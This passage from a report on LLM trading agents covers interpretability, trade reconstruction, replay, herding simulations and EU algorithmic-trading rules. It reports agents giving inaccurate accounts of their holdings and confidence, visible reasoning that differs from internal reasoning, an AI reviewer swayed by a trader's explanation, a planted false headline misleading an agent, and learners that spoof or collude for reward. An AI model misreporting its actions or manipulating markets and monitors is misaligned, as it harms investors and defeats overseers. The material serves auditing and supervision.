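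The topics' contributions to the forecasts mostly make sense. Corporate finance topics accounted for 61% of the total in forecasts of business investment. Financial market topics contributed the most to forecasts of the yield on top-rated bonds, at 31%.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model to divide 100 points among the topics it considered relevant. Its answers partly agreed with the scan. The correlation was statistically significant for ten of the 14 quantities, and the four exceptions included the bond yield and the three-month Treasury bill rate. These results are milder than the "stark disconnect" described in the paper's abstract. Some of the disagreement may come from the scan itself, which approximates each feature's effect and leaves out every feature without a financial label.

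### Changing a model's caution

The researchers next tried to make the model more risk-averse when it chose between an S&P 500 fund and government bonds. Strengthening a single feature, which a public database labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts", shifted its choices smoothly towards the bonds. Prompting it to be 10% or 20% more risk-averse made its choices change abruptly. Prompting also caused abrupt changes in the choices of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

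The prompt also had side effects. Prompting the model to be 100% more risk-averse changed the activity of some other topics by up to half as much as risk aversion itself. In another test, the model had to choose between two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million, so caution should have made no difference. When prompted to be increasingly cautious, the model eventually chose the $7 million project. When the feature was strengthened instead, the model chose the $12 million project every time. A firm that tells its trading agent to "be more careful" should therefore test the agent's other decisions too.

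Steering also corrected a forecasting error. Given news from the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted that the Treasury bill rate would rise because investors would rush to safe assets. Such a rush actually pushes the rate down. Strengthening a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower interest rates, produced the right forecast. But the researchers chose that feature because they already knew what had happened in 2008. A firm trading through a new crisis would not know which feature to strengthen.

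The test closest to trading used about 2.1 million Reuters alerts from 2015 to 2024. The model classed 67.6% of them as good news for the company's shares, although the shares rose in only 48.7% of cases. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment cut the proportion classed as good news to 58.4% and raised the Sharpe ratio (the average return relative to its volatility) of a simulated portfolio from 4.24 to 4.51. When the prompt asked the model to be less optimistic, it classed almost no alerts as good news.

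These experiments show that some of a model's financial concepts can be found and adjusted, but none of the 46 topics is market abuse, and the model's forecasts never affected a price. Even if a feature responded to phrases about spoofing, it might only indicate that a text is about spoofing. To use it as an alarm, a firm would have to show that it also becomes active when the model is planning to spoof.

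### Two smaller trading examples

Tatsat and Shater followed a prediction through the layers of GPT-2, an old and simple language model. They gave it the start of a sentence about the share price of a company with good earnings, then applied the model's final word-choosing step to the output of every layer. The early layers ranked "fall" above "rise", and the later ones reversed this. The method shows where in the model a prediction forms, but not why.

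They also trained a decision tree to predict share price movements from headlines, using autoencoder features from a small Gemma model as inputs. The most useful features included financial terms, company ticker symbols and place names. Place names are an odd basis for predicting share prices, so their usefulness may reflect a coincidence in the training data. An engineer can spot this only because the features have readable labels. Unlike a surrogate tree, which imitates another model's decisions, this tree predicts prices directly.

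### How far developers trust these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain the company's models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Trading agents built on such models would leave less written reasoning for a supervisor to read, so internal monitoring would be more valuable.

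Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has full access to its models and years of experience with them, so a trading firm or regulator has even less reason to rely on such tools alone.

Google DeepMind's team had already given up on reverse-engineering whole models, as explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). According to a summary of his interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda, a researcher on the team, has said that simple probes work surprisingly well and often beat more elaborate techniques, while sparse autoencoders have not lived up to early hopes. A firm that knows which behaviour it fears should therefore probably start with a probe. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what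 to look for.

### What an outside auditor would need

Only some of these methods require the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that it learned in training.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Records of the model's inputs and decisions |
| SHAP | Permission to run the model many times on chosen inputs, and a sample of typical data |
| Probe | Activations from the model, and labelled examples of the behaviour |
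| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text, or an autoencoder already trained for that model and layer |
| Brain scan of a forecast | The autoencoder, and the weights to calculate each feature's effect |
| Steering | The ability to change activations while the model runs |

These methods require access to a model's activations, which limited the research. Lee and Park could probe only open models, and tested GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 without that access. Chen and colleagues could repeat only the prompting part of their risk experiment on GPT-5.5.

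An auditor would face the same obstacle at a trading firm that rents its model from a vendor over the internet. The firm doesn't have the weights, so the auditor would have to go to the vendor. The vendor could keep the weights secret by running the auditor's probe on its own computers and returning only the readings. The auditor would then need assurance that the vendor had used the same version of the model as the trading firm, because a probe trained on one version may give wrong readings on another.

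To recreate the activations behind a particular order, the auditor needs the agent's instructions, everything it had read, and the results its software tools had returned, as well as the model's weights. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks model inspection above an agent's own explanation or its internal logs as evidence, but below confirmation from an exchange or broker.

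## Reconstructing a single AI trade from records

An auditor can apply these methods to a past trade only if the firm kept the right records at the time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues of research on LLM trading agents, proposes testing whether a reviewer can rebuild a single decision from the records alone. The records must show what the agent received, what it retrieved from memory, which tools it used, what it ordered, and whether a person intervened.

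Order records were usually enough to reconstruct a trade made by an older trading program. Engineers could read the program's logic, the firm's books showed what it held, and the same version would do the same thing again if given the same inputs. Order records may not be enough for an LLM agent, because its stated reasons may be wrong, it keeps its own memory that affects later orders, and it may decide differently on a second run.

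### An invented trade in Nvidia shares

Ren and colleagues illustrate the test with a fictional trade. On day 1, an altered headline about analysts upgrading Nvidia reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5. On day 9, a loss prompts a review.

| Step | The agent's account | Record that exposes the problem |
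|---|---|---|
| Day 1: headline arrives | Analysts upgraded Nvidia | The news provider's own feed, which never carried the headline |
| Day 1: belief stored | The outlook is positive | A memory log that links the belief to the headline |
| Day 3: first purchase | The upgrade points to a higher price, with 90% confidence | Past results, in which calls made with 90% confidence were right 60% of the time |
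| Day 5: second order | The outlook is still positive | A link from the order to the belief stored on day 1 |
| Day 5: shares bought | It now holds 3,000 shares | The broker's confirmation that only 800 of the last 1,000 were bought, making 2,800 |

The day 5 order had passed a check against a 3,000-share limit, and the head of the desk had approved it. Neither safeguard involved examining the headline. The missing 200 shares matter because the firm will owe them if the agent later sells all 3,000 shares in its books.

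Checking the provider's feed works here because somebody altered the headline on its way to the agent. It would not have helped with the false tariff post of April 2025. That post did appear on X, so an agent's record of it would have matched the source.

After finding the false headline, the reviewer needs to find every decision it affected. In the example, the links lead to both Nvidia purchases but not to an unrelated bond trade on day 4. None of the agent designs in the survey records which later decisions relied on which belief.

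A trade is harder to reconstruct when a team of agents made it, because one agent may read the headline and another place the order. On a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks outside trading, the best method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence much as a financial auditor would, from weakest to strongest:

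1. The agent's own account, including its reasoning and stated confidence.
2. Internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and changes to memory.
3. Re-performance, which means running the decision again or testing it with altered inputs.
4. Inspection of the model's internal workings.
5. Confirmation from outside the firm, by a broker, an exchange or a public blockchain.

A record's rank also depends on who could have changed it. If the agent can rewrite its own log, the log counts as the agent's account, however detailed it is.

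This ranking is a good guide to how far a reviewer can trust a record, but a weaker guide to how much the record explains. The broker's confirmation shows how many Nvidia shares the firm bought, but not why it bought them. A reviewer therefore needs evidence for each question, and a very reliable answer to one doesn't make up for a poor answer to another.

The survey lists ten signals that a firm should record. They appear here in order from the most to the least common in published research:

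1. The agent's reasoning and confidence.
2. Its inputs, with their sources and arrival times.
3. The model version, prompt and settings.
4. Messages between agents.
5. Results over time, to compare with the agent's stated confidence.
6. Changes to its memory and holdings.
7. The intention and authorisation behind each order.
8. Human approvals and overrides.
9. Records from outside the firm.
10. Replays on identical inputs.

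Rebuilding a decision requires five elements: time-stamped inputs, the reasoning, the link from order to intention, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. Ren and colleagues found no study that records all five, and the closest studies record three.

In one of those three-element studies, the agent can propose a trade but not authorise it. Ordinary software checks the proposal against the firm's rules before issuing a single-use token for that exact trade. In a small test, this design accepted none of 36 unauthorised actions and all eight legitimate ones. An agent that only had the rules in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36 unauthorised actions. The design clearly records who allowed a trade, but not why the agent proposed it.

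The finding about the five elements is provisional. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, and the finding covers only published research. Researchers testing whether models can forecast prices have no reason to record a manager's approval, and trading firms may keep fuller records privately. No one has publicly demonstrated that an LLM agent's trade can be rebuilt from start to finish.

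### Running the decision again

The natural way to check a reconstruction is to replay the decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran LLM agents more than 4,700 times on three simulated tasks: sorting alerts about suspicious transactions, checking proposed trades against portfolio limits, and correcting errors in financial data. A case counted as repeatable if every run reached the same decision. According to the survey, small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, while frontier models were 50% to 96% repeatable.

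These figures are out of date. In September 2026 Khatchadourian excluded the portfolio task because its cases and answer key were inconsistent, and withdrew the claim of a trade-off between repeatability and accuracy. The lowest and highest figures for frontier models both came from that task. On the other two tasks, frontier models were repeatable in 64% to 94% of cases.

The small models weren't all so repeatable either. One with 20 billion parameters was only 84% to 86% repeatable on the two remaining tasks. The steadiest model that used the tools, Qwen 2.5 7B, repeated its decision on all 50 transaction alerts but agreed with the answer key only 38% of the time. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, compared with 20% in the key, and a model that gives nearly everything the same answer will naturally be easy to replay.

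The number of runs also matters, and it varied from three to eight per case. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time has about a 73% chance of giving it in every run if there are three runs, but only about a 43% chance if there are eight.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two newer models on the alerts and data errors, with three runs per case. The table gives the average share of a case's runs that matched its most common result.

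| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, their inputs and their results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The agents usually reached the same decision, but often in different ways. In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and referred the problem to a person each time. But in one run it searched for past corrections with a slightly different term and found nothing, while the searches in the other two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases. The three runs would have looked identical in a log that recorded only tool names.

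### What a failed replay means for an audit

A replay can end in a different decision even if the original record contains nothing false. The model may have sampled different words, the vendor may have changed the model, or the record may lack an input. Recording the model version helps with vendor changes. To account for sampling, the auditor has to replay the decision many times.

Suppose the agent buys Nvidia in nine of ten replays with the headline and in two of ten without it. The auditor then has good evidence that the headline made the original purchase much more likely, though not proof of what caused it. The link in the memory log alone can't establish the headline's effect, because it shows only that the belief was part of the agent's input when it decided.

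A successful replay can also reproduce a wrong decision. In a separate test by Khatchadourian, a small model had to compare two sets of accounts and "escalate" any difference of at least 1,000 cents. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, it wrongly answered "investigate" in all three runs.

Missing records can go unnoticed. Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs and deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from each. The logs still agreed perfectly with one another because they all had the same gap. A check for required tools caught only half of the altered logs, while comparison with a second log, written as each tool finished, caught all of them.

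But both logs came from the same computer process, so anything missing from both would have gone unnoticed. A broker's record protects better against such gaps because another company writes it.

### Alpha Arena's public trades

Alpha Arena provided outside records of AI agents trading with real money. The research firm Nof1 ran this contest in live cryptocurrency markets for 17 days in October and November 2025. Six models each received $10,000, the same instructions and only numerical market data, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* (2025). With each trade, a model gave a reason, a confidence score and an exit plan.

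Nof1 also published the models' wallet addresses, as described in blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*. This let outsiders check the trades on a public blockchain without relying on the models or Nof1.

That was useful because published results differed. Two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, made money and four American ones lost it. But Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* put GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, while ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gave it a final balance of $4,126, a loss of 59%. The articles may have taken their figures at different times. Anyone can check the loss by adding up the wallet's transactions.

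The blockchain could not show why the models made their trades. Ren and colleagues report that the models' confidence did not track their performance, and that in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. By their count, Alpha Arena recorded three of the five essential elements: inputs, reasoning and the link to each order.

The records also could not show whether Qwen was skilful or lucky. Each model had one account for less than three weeks, and Nof1 found that small changes to the prompt affected behaviour. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, HKU Business School's later six-week test on currency markets, Qwen again did best, but DeepSeek fell from second place to last, with a reported loss of 15.1%. The comparison is rough because the markets and model versions were different. Alpha Arena offers little evidence for or against market harm, since accounts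 of $10,000 are too small to move the price of Bitcoin.

### When an agent's books are wrong

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an agent has false information about its own holdings. It ran two kinds of agent on a month of past American share prices, while a separate log kept the true record of trades.

One agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept selling shares it did not have because its books still showed them. Its positions averaged more than six times its capital, and it lost 61% of its money, compared with a 0.9% gain when its books were correct. Its risk controls failed because they relied on the same false figures. A position limit based on the separate log would have stopped the selling much earlier.

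The other agent chose its own steps. Its books didn't record what it had bought, so it kept buying the same stock. The price happened to rise, and the agent gained 9.8% instead of 7.8% while taking considerably more risk. A firm that investigates only losses would not have investigated this gain. Comparing the books with the log after every trade would have caught both errors immediately.

In another test, false entries stayed in the agents' memory from one session to the next. They cut the more flexible agent's return from 7.8% to 1.9% but caused no dramatic collapse, so a manager might easily have mistaken the drop for an ordinary bad month.

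Yan and colleagues planted these errors deliberately, and their simulation left out trading fees. The results show how badly an agent can go wrong when its own records are wrong, but not how often ordinary faults would cause this. According to the survey, no study has yet planted such errors and tested whether comparing the agent's records with a broker's would catch them.

### An AI auditor that cannot change the records

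LLM agents can trade around the clock, and no human team could read every decision. Ren and colleagues therefore propose an audit sub-agent, a second language model that reviews the trading agent's records. The proposal has three layers:

- Ordinary software keeps the records, replays decisions and compares the agent's books with the broker's.
- The sub-agent reads the results, puts together a timeline and drafts findings, each with a reference to the records behind it.
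- A human auditor checks those records and signs off.

The sub-agent cannot edit the records or control the trading agent. It also runs on a different model family, because two copies of one model might miss the same problems.

Nobody has tested the complete design. Its bottom layer is the most convincing part. In the Nvidia example, simple comparisons would catch both the false headline and the missing shares without a language model. The sub-agent would be more useful for checking whether a written reason fits the evidence, or for deciding which of many discrepancies to look at first.

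Experiments give some reason for caution about letting AI reviewers read an agent's explanation. In Luo and colleagues' trading simulation, Claude Fable approved more bad orders after reading the trader's explanation. Khatchadourian found a similar effect in one banking case, where an AI checker decided whether an agent could use an expired referral offer. The checker wrongly approved 18 of 20 requests when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 1 of 20 when it could not. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, which may account for some of the difference.

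A firm that chose the same checker for its consistency would have passed over a more accurate one. On constructed cases with known rules, the checker repeated its verdicts 99% of the time but matched the rules only 55% of the time. A rival checker repeated its verdicts 93% of the time and matched the rules 83% of the time.

Read-only access stops the sub-agent from tampering with evidence, but the evidence may still include misleading text, such as the agent's excuses or a manipulated news story. Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults in simulated trading and counting how many affected decisions the sub-agent finds. Comparing that count with the number the ordinary software finds alone would show whether the language model is worth using.

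### Harm that arises between firms

Even perfect records at one firm would not reveal most of the harm that several firms cause together. If the two bond dealers' systems withdrew their offers together, replaying either dealer's decision would only confirm that it was reasonable, because the replay uses the recorded prices and treats the other dealer's withdrawal as part of the market.

Ren and colleagues cite a lending simulation with the same difficulty. Every agent passed its own fairness check, but together the agents disadvantaged some borrowers.

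Pooling records from several firms would help a regulator find a shared cause for their trades. Suppose the altered Nvidia headline reached agents at 20 firms, and each bought 1,000 shares. Each firm would find one modest purchase within its limits. A regulator with only the order records would see 20 firms buying at the same time, but could not tell whether they had reacted to the same news or reached the same view separately. If the regulator also had the agents' inputs, it could find the common headline. The firms could then replay their agents' decisions without the headline to see whether the buying stopped.

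To make this possible, firms would have to record inputs in a common format and synchronize their clocks. No supervisory text in the survey prescribes a record format for agents.

Pooled records would help less with tacit collusion. Two programs that hold back from competing may have nothing in common except the market's prices, which every other trader sees too. A regulator would still need a forced-deviation test.

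## Project Logos and the search for herding among AI traders

Herding is hard to find in one firm's records because each trade can look prudent on its own. Central banks have started to look for it in simulated markets instead. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The project has LLM agents manage investment portfolios in a simulated market, partly to find out what makes them trade alike.

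### How prudent decisions add up to a crash

Suppose 50 funds each hold $20 million of one company's bonds, and every $25 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. A worrying report about the company comes out. If the funds' agents run on different models and read different sources, perhaps ten sell $5 million of bonds each. The price falls 2%, and nothing more happens.

If all 50 agents run on the same model and read the same report, they may all sell. Their sales would total $250 million and lower the price by 10%. In this example, every fund also has a risk rule that makes it sell another $5 million after a 5% fall. This second round of sales is as large as the first, but bond dealers have become nervous and halved their offers to buy, so the price falls by another 20% of its original level.

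Each agent had a decent reason to sell, and the risk rule is a normal precaution. The damage came from the number of funds selling at once. One fund selling $5 million alone would have moved the price by only 0.2%, too little to trigger the rule.

Agents built on different models can still sell at the same time if they use the same data. Agents that read different articles can also act alike if they run on the same model, because they share its biases. The small Gemma model that Chen and colleagues tested classed two thirds of company news alerts as good for the shares, and funds that all relied on it would share this optimistic bias.

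Herding does not require AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes hedge funds using borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts told the Bank that hedge funds cutting these positions had helped push French bond yields up and prices down. The effect on other markets was limited.

### A measure of herding

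The usual measure comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices*. For one asset in one period, it is

*H* = |*p* − *p̄*| − *A*

Here *p* is the share of active traders who bought the asset, and *p̄* is the share expected to buy, usually the average across all assets in that period. *A* is the average gap between *p* and *p̄* that would arise by chance if every trader decided independently.

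Suppose 80 of 100 agents buy when 50 were expected to. The gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If each agent flipped a coin, the share of buyers would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The average distance from 0.50 would be about 0.8 standard deviations, so *A* is about 0.04 and the measure is about 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

| Buyers among 100 agents | Expected buyers | Gap | Gap from chance | Measure |
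|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 55 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 80 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Selling together counts as much as buying together, as the second row shows. In the last row, agents were buying most assets anyway, perhaps because clients had given them new money to invest, so 80 buyers are much less surprising. Small groups need particular care because chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.19 with four agents.

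A herding measure of 0.26 would be very high for people. Lakonishok and his co-authors found an average of about 0.027 among American pension fund managers.

The measure counts traders and ignores how much each one trades. It also doesn't show why they traded alike, and it can miss a shared model. If 50 agents on one model all buy while 50 on another all sell, the measure is −0.04, slightly less herding than chance would produce. But a single error in either model would move half the agents at once. A supervisor who knows which agents share a model should also calculate the measure separately for each model's agents.

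### What Project Logos will compare

Logos is an agent-based model, a simulation in which each participant is a separate program and the market's behaviour results from their decisions. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will compare LLM-based asset managers under controlled conditions with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will examine how the LLM agents interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time. They also want to know which conditions make decisions more or less correlated.

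According to a BIS project poster, Project Logos also aims to study how the agents amplify shocks when markets are under stress, and to test interventions that might change their behaviour. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report with observations, metrics and ideas for further experiments.

They have not published results. The BIS also has not said which language models it is using, how many agents will trade, or how their trades will affect prices. The effect on prices matters most for judging harm. If trades don't move prices, the simulation can measure whether the agents sell together but not whether their selling leads to more selling, as it did in the bond example.

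The fixed-rule managers are a sensible comparison because ordinary rules can also make funds sell together, but the result will depend on which rules they follow. The LLM agents will look diverse if every rule-based manager keeps 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds, since those managers will all trade alike, but the same agents may look like a herd if each manager has a different rule. The fairest comparison would copy the mix of rules that real funds use.

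### Why earlier experiments disagree

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market with dividends, partially filled orders and an order book that carried over between rounds. The LLM agents had different strategies, information and starting wealth, and explained their decisions in words. They kept to the strategies in their prompts, which makes them useful for experiments, but Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts can produce correlated trading. The experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how large the effect would be in real markets, since nobody knows how similar real firms' prompts are.

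Hansen and Lee (2025), researchers in the Federal Reserve System, found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models herded less than people. They repeated classic laboratory studies in which traders receive private hints about an asset's value and can also see how the market has moved. A trader herds by ignoring its own hint and following the others. The models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people had. They herded in some variations, when the prompt explicitly guided them to maximize profit and following the market was the best way to do so.

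These findings are compatible because the experiments tested different causes of herding. Agents' trust in their own information helps protect against herding when each agent has different information, but it makes them trade alike when they all have the same information.

Suppose 100 agents each get a separate hint that is right 70% of the time, and the asset is a good buy. About 70 agents will buy, and the majority will almost never be wrong. If all 100 get the same hint, they will all buy or all sell, and they will all be wrong 30% of the time. No agent copies another in either case. The herding measure is about 0.16 with separate hints and 0.46 with a shared one, assuming half the agents normally buy. So even a fairly high score can come from many traders reaching the right answer independently.

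### A run on a fund

Another reason to move with the crowd is fear of being the last to withdraw. Suppose 100 investors each put $1 into a fund. Any of them can redeem, which means taking their dollar out now. The fund raises the cash by selling assets quickly, at 80 cents for each dollar of value. The remaining assets grow by 10% and go to the investors who stayed.

If ten investors redeem, the fund sells assets worth $12.50 and each of the other 90 ends up with $1.07, so staying is the better choice. If 60 redeem, the fund sells assets worth $75 and the other 40 get only 69 cents each. An investor who expects a rush should therefore join it, even if the fund was healthy beforehand.

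*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) published by the European Central Bank, describes an experiment in which AI investors played a redemption game of this sort. The researchers varied the economic fundamentals, meaning how likely the fund's investments were to pay off. If fundamentals were very poor, the fund failed whatever the investors did. If fundamentals were very good, the fund could survive even if everyone redeemed, so no investor had a reason to redeem.

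The investors that used Q-learning, the method behind Dou and colleagues' colluding traders, all redeemed even when the fund was strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. After a few defaults, an investor undervalues staying in the fund, and because it then always redeems, it never gets the results that would correct its estimate. The same learning bias made Dou and colleagues' traders stop placing large orders.

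The shared mistake raised profits among the traders, but here it costs every investor money, so a firm that looked for coordination only where profits were high would miss this case.

LLM investors never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. At intermediate levels, where the right choice between staying and redeeming depended on what others did, identical models with identical instructions made different choices. Anand and colleagues used another language model to read the investors' written reasoning and found that the investors had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to causes, but the results are consistent with these beliefs driving the choices. Beliefs rarely diverged when fundamentals were very good or very bad, and more investors expected the others to stay as fundamentals improved.

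The researchers then gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate private signal about the fundamentals. The LLM investors came to hold more similar beliefs and tended to take the same action. The Q-learners did not respond to the signals.

Different information made the LLM investors more alike, although it made the agents in the hint example less alike. In the redemption game, an investor's main difficulty is guessing what the others will do, and a signal that resembles theirs helps it guess. Anand and colleagues present this as a remedy for unpredictable behaviour. It would be a good one when the signals lead everyone to stay, but the signals could also lead everyone to redeem.

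The study shows that the type of AI can affect stability even when the market and the goal are the same. But it used only one kind of game, in which an investor could either stay or redeem, so it doesn't show that LLM agents are safer in general. A supervisor who wants to predict herding needs to know how the agents learn, what information they share, and whether they lose money by acting later than the others.

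### What a simulation can tell a supervisor

In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same crisis and change one thing at a time, whereas a real crisis happens once, with all its possible causes present together. They could start with 100 agents on one model, spread them across five models, and then return to one model but vary the instructions. If the herding measure fell from 0.26 to 0.05 only when the models differed, the shared model probably caused the herding. Researchers would need to run each version many times, because an LLM agent may make different decisions from the same inputs.

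Such results might show that a common model is dangerous if 70% of funds use it, but not whether 70% do. To find that out, a supervisor needs to collect information from firms about their models, data suppliers and instructions. A joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026 covers part of this. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, not just trading, and they measure how independently agents act, not whether they make similar decisions.

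The simulated market also has to respond realistically. Even heavy selling will look harmless if the designers assume that dealers always keep buying, while almost any selling will cause a crash if they assume that dealers stop buying as soon as prices fall. Findings will be useful only if they hold across a range of assumptions.

Making simulated investors more lifelike doesn't remove this problem. FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* describes a market of LLM-powered investors with beliefs, desires, intentions and social influences. These details might make the investors more like people, but each adds an assumption to check against real trading.

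Past crises make poor tests for language models. If a model was trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis, its choices may reflect memory of which banks failed and when prices recovered as much as judgement. Invented crises avoid this problem, but there are no real outcomes to compare the results with.

Openness would help outsiders judge whether the assumptions drove the results. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a study of AI wealth managers that sell at the same time, is a good precedent. It combines real past returns with simulated data, and its code and raw results are public, so anyone can change an assumption and rerun the study.

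A supervisor could also check a simulation against live markets by comparing AI-run funds with human-run funds on the same days. If both groups have a herding measure of 0.20 after surprising news, the news is the likely explanation. If the measure is 0.26 for the AI-run funds and 0.05 for the others, the AI-run funds' models or data are worth investigating. The comparison would require records of which funds' decisions came from AI agents, and preferably which model each agent used.

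### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall warned of herding well before Logos began. In a May 2024 speech quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*, he said that trading agents built on deep neural networks could make the market "increasingly brittle and highly correlated". He wanted firms to train and test such agents extensively alongside other agents in simulated markets. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, from Commons, reports that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets so far, though herding was a possible one.

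In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She thought agents reacting in unison would be more dangerous if their objectives drifted from the original ones. For Breeden, the question is now both whether each firm can use its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do together.

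The Bank has run exercises in which market participants respond to a crisis over several rounds as they learn what the others have done. Breeden said AI should change how the Bank does this work. If firms entered their own agents in such an exercise, the Bank would not have to guess which models and prompts they use, though firms might be reluctant to hand over a profitable strategy.

Hall warned about collusion and lost liquidity in a speech on 11 November called "Principals and Agents". According to Jakubowski, Hall also said that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility.

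In the Financial Stability Report, published 15 days later, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It also warned that shared technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected. According to Business Quarter, the committee thought harm could arise even if each agent did what its owner intended. The committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and wanted safeguards to increase as firms gave agents more authority.

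The Bank has grown more concerned, but these statements rest mainly on AI's growing capabilities, its wider adoption and what could go wrong. They are not evidence that AI agents have already herded in live markets.

### Whether to stop the whole market

A firm's kill switch stops only its own program. In her June speech, Breeden suggested that simulations could explore guardrails that would restrict or halt trading across the whole market if AI models malfunctioned and caused a crash. A news report on Euronext's site listed these among measures "under consideration", which is less tentative than what she said.

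Exchanges already have circuit breakers that pause trading after large price moves, including any caused by AI agents. A new kind of stop would be useful mainly if it acted before prices had moved far or stopped only the AI agents.

Acting early requires recognising a dangerous herd from its orders, but the hint example shows how easily independent traders with good information could look like one. Stopping only AI agents requires knowing which orders are theirs, and it could make the crash worse. If some of the agents were buying or acting as market makers, the stop would remove their buy orders just when sellers needed them.

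Pausing trading for everyone avoids that problem but works only if something changes before trading resumes. The five-second pause during the flash crash helped because buyers came back. Anand and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers to curb mass withdrawals but, judging by their results, a pause might work better for some agents than for others. LLM investors responded to new information about the fund, so a regulator or company might be able to reassure them during a pause. The Q-learners ignored such information, and a pause alone would not change the estimates that made them redeem.

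## What European, British and American rules make firms test, watch and explain

The rules in force apply to one firm at a time, and a stop for the whole market is still only an idea. The most detailed rules are in RTS 6, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). RTS 6 is a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, and has applied since January 2018.

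RTS 6 covers investment firms that use computers to determine such things as the timing, price or quantity of their trades. It does not mention AI. In February 2026 the EU's securities regulator published a non-binding briefing on how to supervise these firms (ESMA, 2026). The rules still apply when a trader approves each order, if a program sets the price or quantity. But they don't cover an LLM agent that only points out an opportunity, provided that no algorithm carries out the trade.

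### Before a learning system trades

Suppose one of the FMSB's two imaginary bond dealers is an EU firm that retrains its reinforcement-learning model every weekend on the past week's trades.

Before the learner's first trade, the dealer must have written methods for developing and testing it, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its release. The tests must ensure that the learner "does not behave in an unintended manner", complies with the rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. A separate conformance test checks that it exchanges orders and data correctly with the trading venue.

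Unintended behaviour is easiest to test for when the logic is written down. Knight's engineers meant their router to stop once it had filled a customer's order, so they could have tested whether it did. The bond dealer's engineers specified only a reward, so if spoofing raises that reward, the learner will pass a test that measures profit. The dealer has to define unintended behaviour as something it can count, such as large orders cancelled just after a trade on the other side of the book. RTS 6 leaves the choice of measure to the firm.

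The firm must also run these tests in an environment separate from its live systems. The European Commission's text does not require other traders in that environment to react to the program's orders, which is a serious gap for learning systems. In Mizuta's experiment, the pump-and-dump appeared only when the market responded to orders, not when the price series was fixed. A firm that tested only on recorded prices could therefore follow the prescribed procedure and never see the manipulation.

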